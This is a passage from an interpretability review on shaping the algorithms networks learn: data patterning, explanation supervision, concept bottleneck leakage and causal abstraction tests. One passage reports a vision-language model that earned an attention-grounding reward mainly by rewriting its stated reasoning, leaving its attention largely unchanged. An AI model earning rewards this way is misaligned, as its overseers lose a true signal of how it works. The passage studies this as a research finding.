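For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet use the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. The coefficient is

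λ = −log₂[ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], as ε approaches zero.

If a network has two weights, u and v, and the loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting example of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the region is a strip. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½.

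A solution with a lower λ has more nearby settings that work almost as well. This matters in Bayesian statistics, where the posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. For two solutions A and B and n training examples, the theory gives

log(odds of A over B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If both losses are equal, the first term disappears and the solution with the lower λ is more probable. The bracket networks train on 200,000 strings, each used five times. With n = 200,000, a difference of 1 in λ would favour the solution with the lower λ by about 200,000 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 would favour it by about 3.4 to 1. A designer who wants Nested should therefore look for data that lower its λ or raise Equal-Count's.

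### Does ordinary training follow the posterior?

Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent, although it doesn't sample from the posterior, tends to find the solutions that the posterior makes probable. They describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Predicting which rule a new network will learn requires the full assumption, but measuring a finished network requires a weaker one. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, treats the neighbourhood of the current weights as a Bayesian model in its own right.

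The earlier results on brackets are a reason for caution, because networks with the same architecture and training settings sometimes learned different rules. If training followed the posterior closely, this would happen only if the two coefficients were almost equal. Li and colleagues also found that weight decay, which discourages large weights, made Nested more common in two-layer networks but less common in three-layer ones. Neither rule is therefore simpler in every network, so a designer would have to measure the coefficients for the architecture being used.

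### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on the induction circuit, using a language model with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each token in part of the training data, they measured 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The second-largest pattern in these measurements distinguishes tokens that continue repeated text from other tokens. Earlier work had linked the same pattern to the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. If the target lies along one such pattern, the pseudoinverse reweights tokens according to their scores on that pattern.

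The researchers multiplied the loss on tokens with a strong repetition score by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each weight. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With a weight of 1, which is ordinary training, the models usually had one induction head and sometimes two. Weights of 2 and 4 made the heads form sooner and attend more strongly to the right earlier token, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

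Removing the tokens also affected the models' susceptibilities to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings. The researchers compared one model for each weight on the original data, and the ordinary model had the lowest loss.

Unsurprisingly, a model fails to learn to continue repeated text when its training ignores that text. A designer could also have found many of the same tokens by searching for repeated word pairs. The experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities can identify relevant data without a hand-written search rule.

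In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions, another way of estimating what each example contributes, to find training text that affects particular attention heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Deleting up to 10% of the examples during the period when induction heads form delayed the heads, and duplicating those examples made them form sooner. Doing the same with random examples, as a control, had little effect. The most influential examples included markup, computer code and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

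However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers had deleted or duplicated the examples. The heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during part of that period. Induction helps predict so much text that a model will usually learn it unless almost all of the relevant signal is gone, as with a weight of 0. When a circuit is this useful, choosing data mostly changes how quickly it forms.

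### Choosing between the two bracket rules

The bracket task is a stronger test because the data can change which algorithm a network learns. Most of Li and colleagues' networks already clustered around Nested or Equal-Count, so patterning only has to make one of these two common outcomes more likely, not create a new rule.

Wang and Murfet proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 30 of these networks, with two or three layers, and measured how 1,024 training strings affected each network's λ.
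2. They compared the average susceptibilities of the three networks closest to Nested with those of the three closest to Equal-Count.
3. They inspected the strings with the largest differences and wrote programs to generate more of the same kinds.
4. They replaced some of the invalid training strings with the generated ones and trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

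This produced two new datasets. An "almost nested" string, such as "(())))", is a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets. An "almost equal" string, such as "))()", has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its tally is below zero for at least as much of the string as it is above zero. Nested and Equal-Count both reject all of these strings.

The table compares the predicted changes in λ with measurements on 15 existing networks. The last column gives the new networks' accuracy on diverging inputs, where a network scores 1 if it follows Nested perfectly and 0 if it follows Equal-Count.

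| Training data | Predicted change in λ | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings made Nested more common, but many networks still didn't learn it.

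This is strong evidence that the training changed the algorithm. The loss contained no probe or other internal measurement that a network could satisfy without changing its algorithm, and both rules would score perfectly on all three datasets. The researchers then tested the networks on inputs that weren't in the training data and on which the rules disagree. A network that accepts nearly all of those inputs isn't following Nested, regardless of its activations.

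The test doesn't show how a network carries out its rule, and a network's match with Nested can be imperfect. Even the three networks that Wang and Murfet used as examples of Nested accepted about 9% of the diverging inputs.

### A correct prediction for the wrong reason

Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings because the theory predicted they would constrain Equal-Count more tightly. Instead, λ fell for both rules. It fell more for Nested, so the balance still shifted toward Nested, as intended. If λ had fallen more for Equal-Count, the same theory would have predicted a shift toward the wrong rule.

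Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear relation to hold. The generated strings made up about 18% of the "almost nested" dataset, while only about 0.5% of random strings are of that kind. They made up a little over a third of the "almost equal" dataset, compared with about 3.7% of random strings.

The content of the strings may also have played a part. In both kinds, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, the smallest possible nonzero difference in a string of even length, so both should be about equally difficult for a network that only counts brackets. But the running tally is below zero only at the last two symbols of an "almost nested" string, whereas it stays below zero for much longer in an "almost equal" string. The first kind could therefore be hard for a network that checks for such drops, and the second kind easy, which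 fits the measured changes for Nested. This explanation is untested.

The experiment also didn't apply the pseudoinverse solution exactly. Some of the strings that most favoured Nested were valid strings with no obvious common feature, so the researchers used invalid strings that were easier to describe. The retraining therefore tested a human summary of the susceptibility results, which may have lost some information in the original weights.

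These results suggest that patterning can identify useful data but can't yet reliably predict what the data will do. A designer can reduce the risk of a surprise by measuring λ on the proposed dataset before training anything new, because this would reveal an unexpected change like the one for the "almost equal" strings. Patterning eliminated Nested completely but was much less effective at producing it. When Nested was the goal, the average network still accepted about half of the diverging inputs, which is a serious limitation if the intended computation is the one that training finds less often.

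### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, even when a plainer one is better. The researchers tried to reduce this bias in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by reweighting 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

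The experiment used RM-Bench, a benchmark that divides comparisons into three groups. In Easy comparisons the better response is also the longer or more formatted one, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the worse response is longer or more formatted. The target was a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on the other two groups. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

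| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 percentage points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Designers may therefore be able to measure susceptibilities in a small model and use them to train a larger one in the same family.

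As a side effect, the method lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers suspected this was because the method had given much less weight to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Restoring their normal weight removed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons. A target that specified 15 losses instead of three also avoided most of the drop, but it lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

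This is good evidence that patterning can change the behaviour of a large model, but much weaker evidence that it can select an algorithm. The target was a set of benchmark losses, not a circuit or the λ of a particular solution. A model could meet it by ignoring style or by learning the opposite bias, toward plain responses. The reweighted model seems to have learned the opposite bias on the harmless requests, where it scored 89.1% on Hard comparisons and 52.2% on Easy ones.

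Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench for both the target and the main test. RewardBench 2 was more independent, but they consulted it when choosing their settings, so the study had no fully held-out benchmark. As in the bracket experiment, the intervention was far too large for the linear theory to guarantee its effect. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

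### What large models would require

A designer first has to know what to measure. For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet already had finished networks that followed each rule. A designer who already has a Nested network could simply keep it, so the method is more useful if results from small networks transfer to large ones. For a language model, the designer would need examples of both the intended and the unintended solution, or a structural measure that distinguishes them. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) is a possible starting point. It used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable groups of tokens in a 14-million-parameter model, and the groups remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But recognising such a group is much easier than describing an algorithm for honesty.

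The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure one version of a model. For the reward model, the measurements took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, and each new target required another training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that controlled changes to training data would provide the strongest evidence of how data affect a model, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because they are expensive.

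The measurements may also be unreliable in large models. Ji and colleagues studied a one-billion-parameter language model that had partly learned to match brackets of four types. They used interventions to identify a circuit for the task, then compared it with the curvature of the loss around each component's weights at 154 points in training. When a component's causal effect changed, the curvature tended to change as well, with a median correlation of 0.51. But this correlation largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of which component was changing.

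They also found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its original size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampled networks were no longer small variations on the trained one. When they kept the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected little except the limits they had imposed. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy in their reward model is not well understood.

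## When explanations are supervised, do the model's reasons change?

Before researchers could find circuits in language models, they tried to give image classifiers better reasons by supervising their explanations, which were usually maps of how much each part of the input affects the answer. Many of these experiments improved accuracy. This is some evidence that the models' reasons improved, but the gains could also have come from *regularisation*. Almost any extra term in the loss makes a network fit its training data less closely, which can improve accuracy on new data whatever the term measures.

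### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, so the network could use either the shade or the digit itself. In the test images the shade was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images.

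Their remedy was to minimise

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i w_i².

The first term is the usual loss, where y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the network's probability for that class. In the second term, x_nd is the brightness of pixel d, and A_nd is 1 if the designer has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the *input gradient*, measures how fast the log-probabilities change as the pixel gets brighter. The last term discourages large weights. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on ordinary digits.

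The penalty could also switch a network from one valid rule to another. In a second dataset of tiny coloured images, one class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours at the top middle, and the other class had neither property. With ordinary training, the network always used the corner rule. When the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, it used the top-middle rule instead. They had to mark only about 5% of the images, or 0.2% if every training batch included marked ones.

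Penalising the gradient at every pixel can improve generalisation on its own, but in Ross and colleagues' colour task the effect depended on which pixels they marked for the penalty. Marking everything except the corners cut the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100, while marking the corners made small training sets less useful.

The digit experiment is better evidence of a changed reason than the colour experiment, because the researchers identified the colour rule from input gradients, which they had also penalised. A zero gradient doesn't prove that a network ignores a pixel. Suppose a network's score jumps from −5 to +5 as a pixel's brightness rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and is flat elsewhere. If the pixel is always 0 or 1 in the training images, the gradient is zero on all of them, but switching the pixel from 0 to 1 reverses the answer. *Model Guidance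 via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) still treats the gradient penalty as the founding method of the field, and describes later work that measures how fragile input gradients are.

### Better explanations without better reasons

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested such penalties on more kinds of misleading cue. They placed pictures of clothes on photographs and added a cue that matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The cue was a coloured square, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the main test, the cue was random.

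The researchers used their knowledge of which pixels belonged to the garment in two ways. Some losses penalised the explanation if too much of the input gradient lay outside the garment. Another loss trained the network on extra copies of each image with everything except the garment blanked out, and did not use the explanation.

The explanation penalties raised the garment's share of the explanation by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the blanked images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose each loss's strength based on accuracy with random cues, so even the small gains may be overstated.

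They then showed the networks images that contained only the garment or only the cue. Blanking most reliably shifted the networks toward the garment, mainly when the cue was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the garment. The explanation penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

Explanation maps based on gradients improved most, while maps made by covering parts of the image and observing how the output changed improved less. This suggests that the training partly changed the gradient maps rather than the evidence the network used.

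The form of the penalty may have contributed. Ross and colleagues penalised the size of the gradient on the cue, but Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the cue's share of the total gradient. Suppose the gradients on the garment add up to 8 and those on the cue to 2, so the cue's share is 20%. If the garment's total rises to 18, the cue's share falls to 10%, although the network is as sensitive to the cue as before. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

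Such results are hard to interpret, as one network trained with a combination of the losses shows. Its accuracy, its answers to the garment-only and cue-only images, and its explanations all improved. But when the researchers blanked out pixels in the order of importance given by the explanations, the explanations predicted the effect on the network's answers less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that training moved the explanations further toward the garment than it moved the network's behaviour.

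### Supervision with irrelevant regions

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a photograph. It can often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises such guessing because the common answers differ between its training and test questions. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, improved test accuracy by training models so that their answers were more sensitive to the image regions that people considered important.

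Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong image regions. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
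| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Accuracy rose by eight or nine percentage points. The choice of regions changed it by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the gain didn't come from the model using the right regions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain on VQA-CPv2 to regularisation that made the models rely less on the answers common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a related dataset with the same common answers in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then replaced the region losses with a term that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. With this term applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

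Training on the human-chosen regions made the explanations match the relevant regions better than training on the wrong ones did. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that the image data given to these models often lacked the objects they were supposed to look at. The methods worked much better once the researchers corrected this. Supervising regions may therefore help when the data includes the relevant objects, but this doesn't change the explanation of the earlier gains.

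Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, applied the idea to a current eight-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing about an image. A second model locates the objects mentioned in each step, and the first earns a reward if two of its attention heads attend to those objects. Average accuracy over 25 benchmarks was 64.3, compared with 63.5 after the same training without this reward and 63.6 with an earlier method that steers attention toward boxes drawn by people. The gain is small, but steering attention toward the centre of the image brought no improvement over the baselines, so the choice of region seems to have mattered.

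The model earned the reward mostly by changing its written reasoning, which then matched its attention better. Its responses became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. When the researchers gave the old and new models the same text, the two rewarded heads put 46.2% of their image attention on the mentioned regions in both cases. The average over all heads in that layer rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1%.

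### Concepts that carry extra information

A *concept bottleneck model* makes the explanation part of the computation. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, g, predicts named concepts from the input x, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. A second network, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone, so the output is f(g(x)). A designer can train f on the true concepts (*independent* training), on the predictions of an already trained g (*sequential* training), or together with g (*joint* training). Joint training uses a loss of the form L_task + λL_concept.

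The model's answer depends only on its concept predictions, but the concepts may still not be all of its reasons. Each prediction is a number that can encode information beyond the concept it stands for, which is called *leakage*.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using only one of ten concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from one concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their single concept value must therefore have carried other information about the x-ray. Independently trained models had about the same error as predictions from the true value.

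Leakage can happen without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Its accuracy was 69%, although the concepts were useless for this task and should have given only 50%. A digit that looks slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being one, so the probabilities contain information about the digit's shape that the second network can use.

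In another of their experiments, three independent numbers, x, y and z, are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model has concepts only for whether x and y are positive. If x and y have different signs, the answer depends on z, so knowing only the true concepts allows at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model was nevertheless almost perfectly accurate. The invented probabilities below show one way to achieve this.

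| x | y | z | Prediction for x | Prediction for y | Sum | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | + | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | yes |
| + | + | − | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | yes |
| + | − | + | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| + | − | − | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | no |
| − | − | + | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | no |
| − | − | − | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |

Every concept prediction is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. The rule "yes if the sum is above 1" is also always correct, because both predictions are 0.2 higher when z is positive.

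*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) ),

where ĉ is the prediction, c is the true concept and y is now the answer. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the true concept for x gives 0.19 bits of information about the answer and the prediction gives 0.50. The total uncertainty is one bit, so the leakage is 0.31.

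An interchange intervention also exposes the problem. The concept is positive in both the third and fourth rows, so replacing the third row's prediction for x with the fourth row's 0.7 should not change the answer. But the sum falls from 1.2 to 1.0, and the answer changes to "no".

Rounding the predictions before the second network receives them removes this leak. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it brought accuracy back down to about 50% on artificial datasets with uninformative concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts can reveal a lot about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires the representation to contain the concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information.

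A low leakage score does not prove success either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image rather than its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs include a similar bypass, and that removing it can make them much less accurate.

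A bottleneck for the bracket task could use the final tally and the record of drops as its concepts. Even without leakage, it could fail in the same way as a probe loss, because f could ignore the record. To prevent this, the designer would have to write f by hand or train it on examples in which the record matters.

### Training for and against a measured property

Researchers have also used training to test whether a pattern they find in networks is important. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied *class selectivity*, the tendency of a neuron to respond mainly to one class of image. Their index for a neuron is

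SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added −α times the average index to the loss, so a positive α promotes selectivity and a negative one suppresses it.

In a network that classified small photographs, suppressing selectivity lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was still at its original level when the index had fallen to 0.12. Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest.

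The network's selectivity might have spread over combinations of neurons, where the index would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, so the training had changed more than the index.

This is good evidence that the networks didn't need their usual level of selectivity, because they worked well without it. The two-point gain is harder to interpret, since the penalty could have helped as a regulariser. Losses in accuracy are also ambiguous, because a penalty can damage other parts of the computation.

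That ambiguity affects the language experiment in Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Language models like BERT develop attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers trained BERT models with

L = L_task + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum covers grammatically linked pairs of words and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

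| Treatment of the pattern | Loss on text | Grammar test | General language tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for learning complex grammar. Suppressing it did hurt grammar, but it also hurt general tasks, perhaps because attention between related words is useful for many purposes. Penalising attention between unrelated words to the same degree would help distinguish between these explanations. The result of promoting the pattern is clearer and more relevant to training targets. Strengthening the pattern did not improve grammar and made the model worse at everything else. The small benefit of brief suppression disappeared with longer training.

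In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) reused this penalty and added one against induction heads. They were studying why language models become worse at predicting human reading times partway through training. Suppressing the specialised heads during training reduced the decline, but disabling single heads in finished models gave mixed results. A pattern can therefore affect what a model learns next, even if removing it later has little effect.

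### Separating a new reason from a side effect

Researchers can test whether a network's reasons have changed by using inputs that separate the possible sources of evidence, such as digits with random shades or images with only the cue. But the content of the supervision may not have caused the change, because regularisation could also make a network rely less on a shortcut. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training with a wrong target of the same form and strength, as Shrestha and colleagues did.

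Experiments that compare training toward the right regions with training toward random ones should also include a model trained with no target. Otherwise, the right regions may do better only because the random ones did harm, as randomly paired heads did in the circuit distillation experiment. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest training toward deliberately uninformative explanations, but they haven't tried it. The same comparison would be useful for activation matching in language models.

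Several common experimental designs can't show whether supervising explanations changed the model's reasons. Higher accuracy on a shifted test set isn't sufficient evidence, because models on VQA-CPv2 improved by relying less on common answers. Explanations produced by the method used in training may improve without the model's reasons changing, and even accurate concept predictions can leak information beyond the concepts themselves.

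Even the best of these designs mainly show which evidence a network uses, not how it combines that evidence. The Nested and Equal-Count rules both depend on every bracket in the string, so a map of relevant symbols could not show which rule a network had learned.

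## When does a match show that the network runs the algorithm?

Unlike a map of relevant inputs, a swap test compares a network with a complete description. Researchers often treat a good match as proof that the network runs the described algorithm. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The network gives the algorithm's outputs and holds its variables at known sites.
2. The outputs depend on those variables as the algorithm says.
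3. This dependence is part of how the network normally works, and neither the swap nor the search for sites created it.
4. No incompatible algorithm passes the same tests.

### A variable that nothing uses

Suppose a task has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The intended computation is

s = a AND b

y = s XOR c,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ.

A network could store s where the probe reads it but compute y by another path. For example, it could compute u = b XOR c, then output u if a is 1 and c if a is 0. This gives the correct y on all eight inputs, because s equals b when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0. The probe also reads s correctly on all eight, but the network never uses s to compute y.

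An interchange intervention reveals the bypass. The eight inputs give 64 pairs of a base and a source. Since s is 0 for six inputs and 1 for two, the base and source have the same s in 6 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 40 pairs. Under the algorithm, the swap should not change the output in these pairs, so a network whose output never changes matches the algorithm in 62.5% of all pairs. It fails in the other 24, where the swap should change the output.

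A network can also pass this test while relying on the bypass. Suppose it stores a second copy, t = a AND b, and reverses the bypass's answer whenever s and t differ. They never differ on an ordinary input, so the bypass supplies the answer every time. After a swap of s, they differ in exactly the 24 pairs where the output should change, so the network is right in all 64. Swapping t instead reveals this mechanism. The algorithm has no variable corresponding to t, so the output should stay the same, but it changes in 24 pairs.

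| Network | Correct outputs | Correct probe readings | Correct after swapping s | Unchanged after swapping t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | – |
| Bypass | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 64 | – |
| Bypass with second copy | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | 40 of 64 |

### Three claims about a variable

These networks show that three claims need separate evidence, and different training targets push toward each of them.

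| Claim | Test | Training target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The variable is present | A probe reads it on new inputs | Probe loss |
| The output depends on it | Swapping it changes the output as predicted | Swap loss |
| Nothing else does the same work | Swapping other parts leaves the output unchanged | Strict swap loss |

Each training target constrains the network only on the inputs and swaps used in training, and only to the extent that the loss falls. A concept bottleneck makes the output depend on the concept predictions, including any extra information that leaks into them. Activation matching can copy a variable along with everything else in the activations, but it doesn't require the output to use that variable. Probe rewards and the choice of training data don't constrain any particular internal variable, so researchers need other evidence that these methods changed one.

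### Causal abstraction as a standard

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a brain, or any physical system, to run a program. An early answer was that a system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet, because someone free to choose the mapping could make very simple objects count as running programs.

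Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as a stricter standard. The network and the algorithm must agree about what would happen under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. If τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's and ω does the same for interventions, then every allowed intervention i must satisfy

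τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network and H is the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction therefore also assigns each variable a separate group of neurons. The plain bypass network fails this standard if s is assigned to the probed site. The version with a second copy passes, because a constructive abstraction may leave some neurons unassigned, including t. Passing therefore shows that the output depends on the variable, but it doesn't rule out that another part of the network does the same work.

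Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. If one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p, but their average does. Researchers therefore apply a one-to-one map to the activations and look for the variables in the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if the objects are alike in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. No set of neurons matched this algorithm, but rotating the activations produced a match. Whether a network counts as running an algorithm thus depends on which maps are allowed.

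### Maps that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the standard becomes trivial if any one-to-one map is allowed. Under five conditions, every algorithm that gives the right outputs is a causal abstraction of every network that does:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
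- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The bypass network shows how a map can create a match. The map can carry out a swap by copying s from the source and, if the new value differs from a AND b for the base input, also reversing the stored values of u and c. The network's output then changes exactly when the algorithm's would, and the score rises from 40 to 64 out of 64. The network still does not use s. The map supplies the link from s to the output by setting activations that no input produces but that give the required answer.

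Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps. Using a flexible non-linear map, they matched an untrained network to the two-step algorithm for comparing pairs, with over 80% of swaps succeeding. For indirect object identification, swap accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models of every size they tested. These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained network can't do the task. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training.

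One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same model, linear maps gave a nearly perfect match only after full training, and the match followed the model's actual ability more closely. But this approach assumes that networks store variables linearly, which some evidence contradicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean toward linear maps for this task, but admit that they can't formally justify the choice.

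Another response is to test whether the map works on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the training and test names were different, the learned map had low swap accuracy on the test names. This suggests that it had memorised details of the training names instead of finding a general variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, because even a contrived map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, and they expect it to do so only if the map reflects how the network works. This position is weaker than the one in the 2022 paper on swap training, where Geiger and colleagues called a causal model that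 abstracts a network a faithful interpretation of it.

The theorem is less of a problem for swap training when the designer fixes the sites in advance. Training then changes the network's weights but not the sites, so there is no flexible map that could produce the match by itself. The problem returns if the designer chooses the sites by running a flexible search on a finished network, because the swap loss at those sites may already be low, leaving little gradient to change the computation.

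### Swaps through dormant pathways

Even a search for a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three internal values. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so it is *dormant*, and the third passes x to the output.

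With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping only the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds completely without changing h₃. It uses the difference between the two inputs' h₁ values to activate h₂.

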